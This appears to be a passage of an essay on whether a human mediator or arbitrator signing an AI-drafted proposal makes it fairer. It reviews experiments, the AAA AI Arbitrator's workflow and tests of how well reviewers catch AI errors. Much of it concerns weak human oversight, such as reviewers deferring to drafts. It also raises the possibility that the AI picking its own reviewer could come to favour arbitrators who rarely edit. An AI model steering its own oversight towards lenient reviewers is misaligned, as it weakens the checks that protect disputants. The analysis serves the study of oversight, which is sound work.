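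However, listening does not explain well why a *reviewer* helps. The civil servant in the rental story never spoke to the owner, yet the process still seemed much fairer when the civil servant was involved. Ratings of benevolence, the quality closest to listening, rose from −1.68 to −0.49, but they did not predict fairness once Yurrita and colleagues controlled for ability and integrity. In the robot-court experiments of 2022, a hearing raised perceived fairness about as much when the listener was a computer as when it was a person. People value both a chance to speak and a human decision-maker, but an institution can provide either without the other.

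Making a machine seem warmer does not clearly make people more willing to let it decide. Bigman and Gray had HealthComp speak in an expressive voice and describe itself as having emotions. Participants rated it as slightly more able to feel, but they did not find it significantly more acceptable as a decision-maker.

In mediation, unlike in the rental story, this belief can be true even when the human's only part in the decision is to sign it. A mediator may spend an hour listening closely to the homeowner and then sign whatever the AI drafts. The homeowner would be right to think that the mediator listened, but wrong to infer that what she said had influenced the figure, unless somebody had passed it on to the AI.

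### The final say

Bigman and Gray also did an early study of machines that advise but do not decide. They told 100 people about the same risky operation and asked who should make the decision. Only 4 chose the computer, 32 chose the doctor alone, and 64 chose the doctor with advice from the computer. Most people therefore accepted a machine's involvement in a grave decision as long as a human made it. But Bigman and Gray call this study relatively inconclusive. It was small, and participants saw the three options side by side, unlike a disputant who receives a single letter. Seeing options together can affect which one people prefer. Yurrita and colleagues report that Nagtegaal found people preferred a hybrid to a human for complex tasks only when they could compare the two directly.

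Later research suggests that people are wary of AI even when it only gives advice. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* describes four studies by Myers and Everett, with 2,604 participants in total, in which trust depended on both the AI's accuracy and the kind of moral reasoning it used. Shryock (2025), in *People are skeptical of AI's role in moral decision-making, study finds*, reports that people preferred human advisers even when the AI gave identical advice. In experiments on withdrawing life support, people approved less of an AI doctor than of a human one, even when the AI only made a recommendation.

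The best evidence that the final say matters comes from comparing experiments. In the rental story, the AI gave its output and the human then decided, which Yurrita and colleagues call advisory control. The hybrid courts of 2026 worked the same way, and in both cases the human made the process seem fairer. In the loan story, the system decided and the human checked some of its decisions, which is supervisory control, and the human made no difference. In an earlier study by Wang and colleagues, a human supervised *every* decision of the algorithm but made no detectable difference either.

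Wang's result counts against the idea that people only want to know that a human looked at their case. Participants in that study could be sure that a human had looked, but this did not help. They still lacked a human who made the decision. But this comparison is across studies that differ in setting, wording and the questions they asked, and Yurrita and colleagues mention their research method as another possible reason for the difference. No one seems to have compared the two kinds of control within one experiment on disputes.

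If the comparison holds, how an institution describes the mediator's approval could matter more than the work the mediator did. "The mediator, with advice from an AI, proposes 5,000 euros" presents the mediator as the decision-maker, while "An AI proposes 5,000 euros, and the mediator has approved it" presents the mediator as a supervisor. Both could describe the same few seconds of work, but the evidence suggests that people would prefer the first wording.

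A mediator who signs without forming an opinion still formally has the final say but isn't using that authority. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that such formal authority can be misleading, since a system may shape the attention and confidence of the person who remains responsible for the final decision. Whether people would be bothered to learn that the mediator only signed depends on why they care about human authority. The signature may satisfy those who think only a human is entitled to decide such things, but it will not satisfy those who expect the human to catch mistakes.

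### What the data can and cannot separate

People still object to machines after a good outcome, so fear of bad results does not fully explain their objections. The loan experiment randomly and independently assigned oversight and the chance to contest, and only the chance to contest helped. The rental experiment shows that a human can raise fairness ratings without having met the person concerned.

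Accuracy and the correction of unusual errors are much harder to tell apart, because the questions about ability cover both. Responsibility and final authority are even harder to separate, because in nearly all of these stories the person who has the final say is also the one who would answer for it, so any benefit could come from either. An experiment could separate them by describing one mediator who may change the AI's proposal but faces no consequences for errors, and another who cannot change it but is liable for it. If a mediator with neither the power nor the liability reassured people equally, that would be evidence against both explanations.

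### Two homeowners with the same letter

Suppose two homeowners, Anna and Maria, are in the same position as the earlier homeowner, and the mediator signs the AI's proposal of 5,000 euros without checking it. Both accept.

Anna mentioned on the sixth page of her papers that her builder had promised by phone to redo a floor for free. The promise isn't in the letter. Anna assumes that the mediator read the page and decided that the promise didn't matter. She is relying on the mediator to make sure the letter is accurate and to correct errors, and the mediator did neither. The signature has even done her some harm, because she might have pointed out the omission if she had thought that the letter came from a machine.

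Maria's case is simpler. She finds 5,000 a little high but would rather pay it than argue for another year. She likes having a named professional behind the proposal, someone she can complain to if the service mishandled her papers. That is a sound reason if the service takes complaints seriously. It remains sound after she learns that the mediator only signed the proposal, because she still knows who is responsible, even if she may think less of the mediator.

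Either of them might also have accepted because the mediator had listened to her, which could be true even if the listening didn't affect the figure. Or she might have thought the mediator had the authority to settle the matter. That would be a mistake even if the mediator had written every word, since she was free to refuse. If Anna believes 5,000 is a fair figure, she may well be right, because the AI could have judged the case better than the mediator would have, but the signature isn't evidence that the figure is fair.

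Both women would give the same answer on a satisfaction survey. To find out which of them had been misled, the mediation service would have to ask each woman what she thought the mediator had done.

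## What changes in mediation, where parties can refuse

In the court experiments of 2026, a judge's brief review was enough to make an algorithm's recommendation seem fair. The people in the experiments' scenarios were bound by the result. In mediation, a homeowner can refuse a mediator's request that she pay 5,000 euros, so she may care less about having a human mediator than a defendant cares about having a human judge.

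Two of the beliefs that may explain why having a human involved reassures people matter much less in mediation. The homeowner doesn't need a human to have the final say, because no settlement can happen without her. She also has less need for someone to correct errors, because she can refuse to agree until they are fixed. Thibaut and Walker's theory is consistent with this, since people who keep control over the decision have less to fear from whoever runs the process.

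But the right to refuse helps her only as far as she can tell a good proposal from a bad one. Most homeowners have little idea what a court would award for defective building work. Turning down 5,000 may mean a lawsuit, legal fees and a judgment for the full 8,000. She is therefore likely to treat the mediator's figure as evidence of what is reasonable, and to give it more weight if she trusts its source. On this view, credibility matters more in mediation than in court, because a judge can decide a case without convincing the losing side, while a mediator needs both parties to agree.

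Disputants may care little who wrote a proposal if they compare its terms with what they want. If they rely instead on the judgment behind it, their acceptance could depend on the mediator's name.

### A mediator has to persuade

The mediators whom Garcia Ayala and colleagues interviewed see persuasion as a central part of their job, and they have to earn people's trust before they can persuade them. One recalled a husband who wanted to leave his wife on the street. The mediator had no power to forbid this, but stepped in and tried to persuade him until the couple reached a fair agreement.

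A human can lose that trust too. Another mediator went to a school to calm violent clashes between Central American and Armenian students, and brought a junior colleague who shared the Central American students' background. The colleague chatted with those students in Spanish slang, then got caught up in the emotion and started telling students that what they had said or done was wrong. The Armenian students withdrew, and the mediation stalled.

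These are mediators' own accounts, and people in any profession may overrate their personal touch. One divorce mediator said her clients often overestimate how well they would do in another process. She felt unable to tell them so, but thought an AI could give them a probability. She also imagined a future in which she would read the transcripts of AI-led sessions and step in only when there was a problem. That role resembles the bank employee's occasional checks in the loan experiment, which made no detectable difference to perceived fairness.

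Her division of labour roughly matches the research that Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy review. People tend to value algorithms in legal matters for accuracy, consistency and impartiality, and humans for empathy and the chance to be heard. They also view AI more favourably than humans early in a legal process and less favourably later. An AI that sorts documents or estimates the chances in court should therefore meet less resistance than one that hears a grievance or decides. Dispute resolution professionals seem to make a similar distinction. In one survey, they gave an average score of 3.94 to an online platform for communicating with the court, but only 2.18 to AI that would assist with case handling and decisions. But much of this research is older than today's language models, and Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy expect the difference between human and machine strengths to become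 less clear.

The chapter also lists control over the outcome among the factors that shape people's preferences. It cites Ayelet Sela's *Can Computers Be Fair?* (2018), an experiment on automated and human-powered online processes in both mediation and arbitration. That is the right comparison for the homeowner's case because it covers both a process people can refuse and one that binds them. But the chapter doesn't give the size or direction of control's effect, so the citation alone doesn't show that a human matters less in mediation.

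### Korean participants and an AI's settlement plan

The most direct evidence comes from a South Korean experiment with 1,000 participants, described in *Mediating under the Shadow of AI* (Park, 2026). It concerned court-annexed mediation, which takes place under a court's auspices but which the parties can refuse. Park, a law professor and former district court judge, studied two jobs an AI might do, running the process as a chatbot mediator or writing the settlement plan.

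If she combined the two independently, as her results suggest, there were four arrangements, two of them hybrids:

| | A human wrote the plan | An AI wrote the plan |
|---|---|---|
| **Human mediator** | Human alone | Hybrid: a human deals with the parties, an AI supplies the terms |
| **Chatbot mediator** | Hybrid: an AI deals with the parties, a human supplies the terms | AI alone |

The hybrid in the top row most closely resembles a mediator signing an AI's draft, but nothing in Park's summaries indicates that the human mediator reviewed or approved the plan.

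Participants were sceptical of AI mediation at first, but much less so after going through the process and seeing the proposal. They then judged the AI's plans fairer and more accurate than the human ones. *Mediating under the Shadow of AI*, an earlier summary that Park presented at a conference in December 2025, reports that neither the chatbot nor the AI's plan significantly affected participants' willingness to accept the plan or their satisfaction with the mediation.

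Unlike in the courtroom experiments, participants rated the AI's plan itself as fairer than the human's. For these participants, a mediation service would not have needed to add a human's signature to make an AI's plan seem as fair as a human's. But if the two plans were different texts, the ratings may reflect the quality of the plans more than their source.

The later summary adds that perceived fairness and accuracy "fully mediated" acceptance and satisfaction, in the statistical sense of mediation. This can be true even though the AI's plans had no significant effect on acceptance. Suppose that an AI's authorship raises perceived fairness by 0.3 points, and that each extra point of perceived fairness goes with 0.5 points more willingness to accept. The AI's plan would then raise willingness by only 0.15 points. If 500 people saw each kind of plan, and their answers on a seven-point scale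 varied as much as those in the 2023 study of public authorities, Park had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.27 points. A direct comparison could easily miss an effect of 0.15, even if both of its steps were clearly detectable.

The same arithmetic limits what the experiment can show about the hybrids. With 250 people in each of the four groups, the smallest detectable difference between any two groups rises to about 0.39 points. A human mediator could therefore modestly change acceptance of an AI's plan without Park detecting it.

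Her results on explanations are harder to interpret. A general explanation, about the rules behind the proposals, increased acceptance when a chatbot ran the mediation. A specific explanation, about why this proposal suited this case, reduced acceptance when a human had written the proposal. The cause is unclear. Detailed reasons may give a party more to disagree with, but that should apply to an AI's proposal as well. The finding could still matter for sign-off, because the letter that the mediator signs looks to the homeowner like a human proposal with a specific explanation. If Park's result holds outside her experiment, putting the AI's reasoning under the mediator's name might make the homeowner less willing to accept.

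Park concludes that AI can add to the legitimacy of mediation as long as the parties keep control of the decision. Her experiment doesn't seem to have tested that condition, since neither summary mentions a version in which the plan was binding. The contrast with the courtroom studies fits her conclusion, but those studies also differed from hers in using American participants, different disputes and older kinds of AI. A cleaner test would give all participants the same AI proposal and tell half they had to accept it.

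The initial scepticism may be the more practical finding. Participants in an experiment finish because they have agreed to take part. A real disputant who dislikes the idea of a chatbot may never start, and so never learn that she would have liked its proposal. A human could therefore matter most in getting people to enter the process, a part of acceptance that ratings of the final plan don't measure.

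### The same advice from a screen, a person and a robot

An experiment at Aarhus University in Denmark, published in 2020, tested what happens when different messengers deliver the same program's advice. The researchers recruited 286 people and paired each woman with a man. Each pair represented Sarah and Peter, who were splitting up their technology company and had to divide five things, the most important being a patent. Each side privately knew of an investor who might buy the patent and back that side's plans. The two sides had to share what they knew to discover that such a sale would suit them both.

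After a first round of 15 minutes, some pairs took a short break. Others had 25 minutes of mediation per person before they negotiated again. The mediation always followed the same program, which included questions about the issues, an estimate of how flexible the negotiators were, and advice such as breaking a large issue into smaller ones. Some people used the program on a screen. Others went through it with a human mediator, who gave them the advice. A third group interacted with the Telenoid, a small robot with a deliberately neutral appearance, whose movements a human operator controlled from the next room.

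In the human and robot versions, a person delivered advice that the software had worked out. The human mediator did not detectably increase agreements over the screen. Compared with the break, the effect on agreements was 0.17 for the human mediator, 0.30 for the screen and 0.41 for the robot, where 0 means no effect. People were most satisfied with their results after the robot (5.11 out of 7), followed by the screen (4.82), the human mediator (4.55) and the break (3.92). The robot's lead over the human mediator in agreements is uncertain, with a two-sided p-value of about 0.06, and some of it may come from the novelty of talking to a robot.

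People who dealt with the human mediator or the robot found the mediator more helpful in addressing problems than people who used the screen did. They may also have come to trust the other side more, although that difference could be due to chance. In an earlier experiment with a forerunner of the program, negotiators also found a human mediator more helpful than the software, but pairs who used the software together reached more agreements than pairs who had the human mediator.

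This is evidence against the idea that a human presence is enough to move parties towards agreement. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of a mediator's credibility, because these mediators had to follow a script. They couldn't draw on experience or depart from the program's advice, and the negotiators had no particular reason to trust them. A mediator who signs whatever the AI drafts may be in much the same position, except that the disputant may believe the text reflects the mediator's own judgment.

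### AI mediation without the label

Hale and Gratch made this kind of comparison with a modern language model in their experiment on the dispute over a basketball jersey. An AI mediator joined 55 of the disputes, a novice human joined 50, and 59 had no mediator. Hale and Gratch wanted to know how a mediator affected emotions and whether one could help the two sides find trades that left both better off.

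Before the dispute, each seller divided 100 points among four issues: the refund, the buyer's bad review, the seller's own review of the buyer, and the apologies. The AI that played the buyer always put 57 points on the refund and 14 on keeping its review up. For example, a seller might put 70 points on getting the buyer's review removed and 10 on each of the other issues. If the buyer gets a full refund and removes the review, the buyer gains 57 points and the seller 70, a total of 127 from these two issues. If the buyer gets no refund and leaves the review up, the buyer gains 14 and the seller 10, a total of 24.

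Hale and Gratch measured the room for such trades by calculating how similar the two sides' priorities were, using the cosine of the angle between the two lists of points, and subtracting that from 1. A score near 0 means that both sides care about the same things in the same proportions. The seller in this example would score about 0.59, while a seller with the average priorities would score about 0.08.

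The AI mediators suggested a trade at 38% of their opportunities to step in, compared with 7% for human mediators. Their suggestions were also more concrete. An AI might propose a returned jersey, a full refund and two updated reviews, while a human told both sides that they would have to compromise. In disputes with more room for trades, sellers did better with an AI mediator than with a human one (p = 0.04). The two sides' combined points were also higher with an AI mediator, but that difference narrowly missed the usual standard of significance (p = 0.056).

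The average negative emotion score of the seller's messages fell from 0.24 before an AI mediator's message to 0.18 after it, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score did not fall significantly after a human mediator's message. Another language model assigned these scores, and its ratings agreed moderately with people's ratings for anger but hardly at all for fear.

Calmer messages and better trades did not clearly lead to more settlements. The parties walked away in 47% of disputes with an AI mediator, 54% with no mediator and 58% with a human one. These differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.53), and the groups were too small to reliably detect a gap of less than about 27 percentage points. Both kinds of mediator could see each side's priorities from the start, which a real mediator has to work out.

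None of this shows how disputants react to knowing that a mediator is an AI. The sellers learned who had been an AI only after the dispute, though some may have guessed earlier. Those with an AI mediator first spent about five minutes on average in a virtual waiting room, much as if they were waiting for a person. The experiment compared what the mediators did and didn't test the effect of an AI label, as the courtroom studies were designed to do. It suggests that an AI can mediate at least as well as an untrained human when disputants haven't been told it is an AI.

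The label could still undo this advantage. Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy describe experiments on legal advice, which people are also free to ignore. Participants were more willing to act on a language model's advice than on a lawyer's when they didn't know the source, but they relied more on the lawyer when they knew the adviser was a human lawyer. The quality of the text and the name attached to it can therefore have opposite effects on whether people follow advice. To measure both effects in mediation, researchers would need to vary who the mediator is separately from who the parties think it is.

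### Human mediators who act like the AI

In an earlier study, *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?*, Hale, Kim and colleagues collected 98 disputes over the same jersey, with people as buyer, seller and mediator. They then removed the mediator's messages and asked a language model, at each point in the conversation, whether it would have stepped in. They measured how closely the human's timing matched the model's choices.

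In the half of the disputes where the human mediator stepped in at times closer to the model's, 11% ended without agreement, compared with 29% in the other half. When closeness was measured on a continuous scale, its link with agreement was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), but disputants rated the process as fairer when the timing was closer. Disputes were also significantly less likely to end without agreement when the human and the model gave the same reasons for stepping in, such as a misunderstanding or an unreasonable demand.

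These are correlations, and calm disputes could explain the one for timing. A sensible mediator and a language model will both stay quiet in a calm dispute, so their timing will match, and the dispute is also likely to settle. This problem affects the second measure less because Hale and colleagues left out disputes in which the mediator never stepped in. But a clear and reasonable dispute may still be easier both to diagnose and to resolve.

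The human mediators' presence did little by itself. Disputes settled 81% of the time when the mediator stepped in and 77% when the mediator didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The mediators also rated their own performance higher than the disputants did. All of them were novices from a crowd-work site, with no professional reputation for the parties to rely on. If a mediator's influence comes from earned credibility, these experiments left most of it out. They can show that an ordinary person in the role has little effect, but not what an experienced mediator's name would add to an AI's proposal.

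### A fallback figure from ChatGPT

One mediator, Myer Sankary, has used an AI's figure in an actual dispute. *AI Mediation*, from the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School, retells the case from an article by two other writers. A landlord wanted $550,000 from the guarantor of a lease, who refused to pay more than $120,000. When the talks stalled, Sankary asked ChatGPT what figure to propose. It suggested $275,000, which he thought was more than the guarantor would pay.

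He withheld ChatGPT's figure and asked the parties' lawyers whether their clients would accept it unseen if they still couldn't agree. The lawyers said yes. The two sides then resumed negotiating, and the landlord accepted an offer of $270,000. They asked for ChatGPT's number only after signing, and both remained satisfied with their deal.

Sankary hid only the number, and the lawyers knew throughout that it came from ChatGPT. The Program on Negotiation says the parties settled because their scepticism about AI made them keen to resolve the matter themselves. That is plausible, but a sealed number from a retired judge might have worked just as well, because each side risked a figure close to the other's position and could remove that risk by negotiating a deal.

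By agreeing to the fallback, the parties also gave up their freedom to refuse if the talks failed, which is the feature that sets mediation apart. They responded by making sure that the AI would not decide. This fits the idea that people mind an AI less when they can say no to it, but one successful case can't confirm it. The final sum was within 2% of a number that neither side had seen. This may be coincidence, or Sankary, who had seen the number, may have unintentionally nudged the talks toward it.

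### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned real disputants to a mediator who signs an AI's proposal, a mediator who co-leads with an AI, and an AI alone. Park's participants responded to a case in a web experiment. The Danish participants and the jersey sellers played roles, with at most a small payment at stake. The parties in Sankary's case had real money to lose, but there was no comparison group.

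*Using AI in Small-loan Mediation* (Huang, Liu and Tang, 2024) is the advance registration of the largest relevant trial with real cases, and it contains no results. The researchers planned to work with a Chinese mediation centre on 5,000 disputes over unpaid loans, typically of less than $10,000. In a randomly chosen half of the cases, the mediator would see an AI's estimate of the chance of a settlement before each session. The trial would measure the time spent, the number of sessions, the settlement rate and the debt collected. It would show whether mediators who consult an AI in private get better results, but it would not measure what the parties think or vary what they see of the AI.

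*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment with a large European savings bank on whether human involvement in an AI-based service benefits its users. The users were investors, who can ignore a recommendation, as parties in mediation can. But investors aren't in a dispute with anyone, and they can act on a recommendation without another person accepting it too.

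A trial in mediation would have to be large. Suppose 60% of disputes settle when an AI makes the proposal alone. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase to 65% when a mediator signs it, researchers would need nearly 1,500 disputes in each group. Detecting an increase to 70% would take about 350 in each group. The 5,000 cases that Huang and colleagues planned for would be enough to compare sign-off, co-leading and an AI alone, provided a mediation centre let them vary what the parties see as well as what the mediator sees. Researchers should also check months later whether the parties have kept to the agreement. According to a slide in a presentation on UNCITRAL's website (2026), settlement rates alone won't show whether AI mediation works if feeling heard is part of what makes a mediated agreement last.

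## How much of the outcome the human actually shaped

A mediation service can ask disputants what they think the mediator did, but their answers are useful only if someone knows what the mediator actually did. Saying that the mediator was "involved" can mean that the mediator had authority (could have changed the result), made an effort (examined the case), or had influence (the result would have been different without the mediator).

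In the dispute between the builder and the homeowner, the AI proposes that she pay 5,000 euros. A mediator who signs the proposal without reading it has authority but makes no effort and has no influence. A mediator who studies the papers for an hour and concludes that 5,000 is right has made an effort but hasn't changed the figure. A mediator who lowers it to 4,900 without opening the file, because a less round number looks more carefully worked out, has influence without effort. And a trainee who notices a missing invoice and tells the mediator can change the result without having any authority.

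Anyone can check the human's authority by reading the rules. Effort is harder to check, because people's accounts of how they decide are unreliable. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes a 1975 study in which judges claimed to weigh many factors when setting bail but appeared to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. American federal judges in trademark cases apply tests with up to thirteen factors but seem to use only two. These judges had no AI, so a human who decides alone may also examine less than people assume. Influence is the hardest to establish, because nobody saw what the outcome would have been without the human.

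### Weight of advice

Psychologists who study advice often ask people for an estimate, show them somebody else's, and then ask for a final answer. The weight of advice is how far a person moves from their own first estimate towards the advice, as a fraction of the distance between the two:

(final figure − own estimate) ÷ (advice − own estimate)

Suppose the mediator reads the papers and judges 3,500 euros to be reasonable, then sees the AI's 5,000, and finally presents 4,700 to the parties:

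(4,700 − 3,500) ÷ (5,000 − 3,500) = 1,200 ÷ 1,500 = 0.8

The mediator moved four fifths of the way to the AI's figure, which is a weight of 0.8 on a scale where 0 means the mediator ignored the AI and 1 means the mediator adopted its figure. The homeowner would pay 4,700 euros, which is 300 less than the AI proposed and 1,200 more than the mediator would have proposed without it. The mediator did influence the figure, but much less than a letter with only the mediator's name on it would suggest.

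The measure becomes erratic when the two estimates are close. If the mediator had started at 4,900, a move of 50 euros would give a weight of 0.5, and if both had started at 5,000, the weight would be undefined because the formula would divide by zero. The measure also doesn't show why the mediator moved. The AI may have found an invoice that the mediator missed, or the mediator may not have wanted to argue with a machine. Because the measure covers only numbers, the weight of advice is still 1 when a mediator leaves the sum at 5,000 but changes the deal considerably by adding the builder's promise to redo a floor.

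### When the mediator sees the AI's figure first

Now suppose the mediator sees the AI's figure of 5,000 before reading the papers. The mediator then settles on 4,700 and sincerely regards this as an independent estimate. Since the final figure is also 4,700, the calculation gives (4,700 − 4,700) ÷ (5,000 − 4,700) = 0. The AI's measured influence is zero, although without it the mediator would have said 3,500. Nobody, including the mediator, can recover that number afterwards.

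Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list this pull of an initial number, called anchoring, among the biases that experiments have found in judges and jurors. In *The Impact of AI Errors in a Human-in-the-Loop Process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments in which participants judged defendants in simulated criminal cases. They saw what they believed was an AI's assessment either before or after giving their own judgment. Incorrect assessments made participants less accurate, particularly when they saw the assessment first.

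Having mediators write down a figure before they see the AI's would therefore make the AI's influence measurable and probably reduce the harm from its mistakes. But mediators would have to read the whole file first, which would use up much of the time the AI was meant to save, so a service could ask for this in a random tenth of its cases. It could also hide the AI's proposal from the mediator in a random half and compare the average figures in the two halves. That would show how much the AI changes mediators' figures on average, but not how much it affected any one homeowner's case.

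### What a low override rate can mean

A simpler statistic is the override rate, the share of the AI's proposals that the reviewer changes. Any service that stores the AI's drafts can calculate this rate by comparing them with the versions it sent to the parties.

Suppose two services each handle 100 cases, and the reviewer changes five drafts in each. In the first, the AI made five mistakes and the reviewer caught them all. In the second, the AI made 40 and the reviewer caught five. Both have an override rate of 5%, but the first has a good AI and an attentive reviewer, while the second sends out 35 faulty proposals under a mediator's name.

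The services could tell the two reviewers apart by planting errors in some drafts and withdrawing those drafts before they reach the disputants. If twenty drafts each contained one error, the attentive reviewer should catch nearly all of them, while the other, who catches one mistake in eight, should catch two or three. The test can't cover every part of mediation, because there is no official right answer to whether the homeowner should pay 3,500 or 5,000. But mediators would agree that it is a mistake to add up a sum wrongly or to leave out of a letter a promise that appears on the sixth page of her papers.

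A high override rate also doesn't prove that the human's influence is improving the results. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report a study of 62 judges by Angelova and colleagues, in which some judges did better than the algorithm when they departed from it. They seemed to pick up useful details, such as aggravating circumstances. Others did worse, and were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of whether someone will misbehave before trial. In Stevenson and Doleac's study of sentencing, judges who departed from the algorithm's advice tended to give Black defendants longer sentences.

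### Whether reviewers defer to the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation without enough scrutiny. If it is common among reviewers, they will rarely use their authority to change the outcome, even when the AI is wrong.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examines 41 such policies and argues that they fail because people cannot do the oversight the policies require. Worse, he argues, the policies lend legitimacy to flawed tools, since an agency can point to the human instead of fixing the algorithm. This is close to human-washing, but it can happen without anyone intending it. Green would shift responsibility to the agency, which would have to justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and submit both to public review.

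Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, by contrast, conclude that the evidence doesn't suggest judges over-rely on tools that estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime or miss a court date. They found that the tools have at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions, and that judges often override them. In Stevenson and Doleac's study, the tools' recommendations had less effect over time.

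The researchers' best evidence is a randomized field trial, the first of its kind, in which judges saw a risk score in some cases but not in others. When judges saw the score, they followed its recommendation 70% of the time, but they might have made the same decisions without it. If, for example, they would have matched the recommendation in 68% of cases without seeing the score, then showing it raised agreement by only two percentage points. The researchers found no significant difference between cases with and without the score in how often judges released people who went on to offend or were strict with people who would not have.

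Despite this null result, the scores may have had a small effect. The trial covered 1,891 cases, and the main outcomes occurred in close to 30% of them. If half of the cases were in each group, the researchers had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about six percentage points. The scores may also have influenced judges without changing the error rates, by improving some decisions and worsening others.

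Other evidence in the review is mixed. In a laboratory experiment, people changed their prediction in 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. A meta-analysis of 22 observational studies found that the odds of incarceration were 37% lower when courts used risk tools. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this a small reduction, but it would lower an incarceration rate of 50% to 39%. More than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias, so the true effect may be larger or smaller.

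Much of this evidence is compatible with Green's claim that people oversee algorithms badly. A judge who often overrides an algorithm without making fewer mistakes fits that claim quite well, since ignoring a score involves no more scrutiny than obeying it. In a 2019 experiment, Green and Yiling Chen found that people predicted reoffending more accurately with an algorithm's help but still did significantly worse than the algorithm alone. However, the review weakens the expectation that people will simply follow a machine's recommendation.

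It is doubtful that this reassurance extends to an AI that drafts settlements or awards. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi left out tools that write documents, and most of the instruments they cover use older statistical methods that produce a score. A judge with a score still has to make the decision, and disagreeing with the score takes no more work than agreeing. A reviewer with a finished draft can agree by signing it, but to disagree must find the flaw, work out a different sum and rewrite the reasons. Unlike a score, the draft also contains an argument for its conclusion. Mediators who review a language model's drafts could therefore easily defer more than judges do to a risk score, but the trials with judges cannot show whether they would.

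### The AI Arbitrator, step by step

The American Arbitration Association opened its AI Arbitrator to users on 3 November 2025 (*AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). Its awards are normally binding. The service handles two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents, without witnesses. As of July 2026, it takes only claims for money and offers no binding arbitration in California (American Arbitration Association, *Release Notes*, 2026). The National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) also mentions a limit of $25,000 per claim, which does not appear in the association's rules. Lerner (2026), in *Arbitration*, wrote in May that the association planned to add other kinds of dispute later in the year.

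The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) set out most of the procedure, and its product page, *AI Arbitrator*, describes who sees what. The table shows where each person can change the result.

| Stage | What the AI does | What the parties can change | What the human arbitrator can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing | Nothing that affects the result | Whether to use the service, and whether the award will bind them | Nothing yet |
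| Submissions | Summarizes the claims, evidence and legal sources | Their evidence and arguments, and errors in the AI's summaries | Nothing yet |
| Appointment | Picks the human arbitrator from the association's list | They can object and get another arbitrator | Nothing yet |
| Case summary | Writes up the case, the positions, a timeline and the key issues | They can comment on mistakes | The summaries of the key issues |
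| Legal analysis | Analyses each key issue | Nothing, and they don't see it | The arbitrator can give the AI feedback and have it redo the analysis |
| Draft award | Writes an award with brief reasons and sums of money | Nothing, and they don't see it | Everything |
| After the award | Nothing | They can point out clerical errors and miscalculations | Only those errors |

The parties therefore have most of their influence at the start. If a homeowner sees that the case summary leaves out the builder's promise, she can still say so. But if the AI mentions the promise in the summary and then gives it no weight in the analysis, she won't find out until the award arrives, when the arbitrator can no longer revisit the decision. She has to rely on the arbitrator to notice the problem before then.

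The arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft. Before the draft is written, the arbitrator also corrects the list of issues and comments on the analysis. This is better than only reviewing a finished award, because correcting the issues can change everything that follows.

Less encouragingly, the AI organizes and summarizes all submissions before the human arbitrator reviews them, according to the association's January update, *AI Arbitrator* (2026). The arbitrator can presumably go back to the original papers, but will tend to read the AI's summary first. None of the published steps requires the arbitrator to write down a figure before the AI drafts one. Without that figure, nobody could calculate the weight of advice for these awards. The arrangement also resembles the one in which Agudo and colleagues found that an AI's mistakes did more harm.

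The AI also picks the human who will review its work, and the rules do not give the criterion. This hardly matters if the software chooses by availability and checks only for conflicts of interest, but it would matter a great deal if the software came to favour arbitrators who rarely edit, because they would finish sooner and look more efficient.

Humans also shaped the AI. According to Mondaq's *International Arbitration*, the association trained it on more than 1,500 past construction awards and refined it with help from arbitrators. One of them, Pipkin, recalls in *From Skeptic to Steward* that in 2025 he and other construction lawyers tested its outputs and the logic of each step, and that the developers took up their comments week after week. A draft award therefore contains a good deal of human judgment, though the people who supplied that judgment never read this homeowner's papers.

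### How deeply the arbitrator reviews

In *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, published in October 2025, the association says that an experienced arbitrator checks every output for "logic, fairness, and legal soundness". The arbitrator is responsible for finding and correcting any deficiencies, and receives special training in reviewing the AI's analyses. These standards are sensible, but a party can't tell from them whether the arbitrator will open the exhibits or read only the AI's description of them.

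The association's accounts of who decides are hard to reconcile. It promises "100% Human Judgment" on its product page and says there that the AI doesn't make case decisions on its own. Under its rules, however, the parties consent to have the AI "make a preliminary decision", which the human then reviews. A February 2026 post, *AI Arbitrator*, calls arbitration's future "AI-led and human-guided". The original 2025 rules had the human "reviewing, validating, and finalizing" the AI's decision, and the association added "revising as needed" in February 2026. The arbitrator could already rewrite any part of the draft under the original rules, so the addition didn't change the arbitrator's authority.

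A lawyer writing on Mondaq in March 2026 noted that the association had published no firm guidance on how deeply the human would review the submissions and the award, and wondered what would happen once large numbers of cases became routine. The association expects the AI to increase the number of cases, which it presents as an opportunity for arbitrators. Research on automation bias gives some reason for concern about that increase, since workload affects how people respond to a machine's advice. In Mealey's International Arbitration Report's *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator*, the lawyer Omer Er says that the human must be an active editor of the draft and not a "passive endorser", but the rules permit either.

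The software requires arbitrators to give feedback on the key issues before they can move on to the sums of money. Until the association fixed it in the July 2026 update, a fault let them continue without finishing that feedback. The association didn't report whether any arbitrator had skipped the step. Even without the fault, the software can't ensure that an arbitrator responds thoughtfully to an analysis.

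A fault that remained after the update shows why the arbitrator's effort matters. In certain cases, a page of highlights may wrongly indicate that the claimant never submitted a position statement. An arbitrator who trusts the highlights instead of opening the file, where the statement is easy to find, may decide the case as if the claimant had made no argument. The association asks users who run into the problem to get in touch so that it can confirm that the arbitrator has everything.

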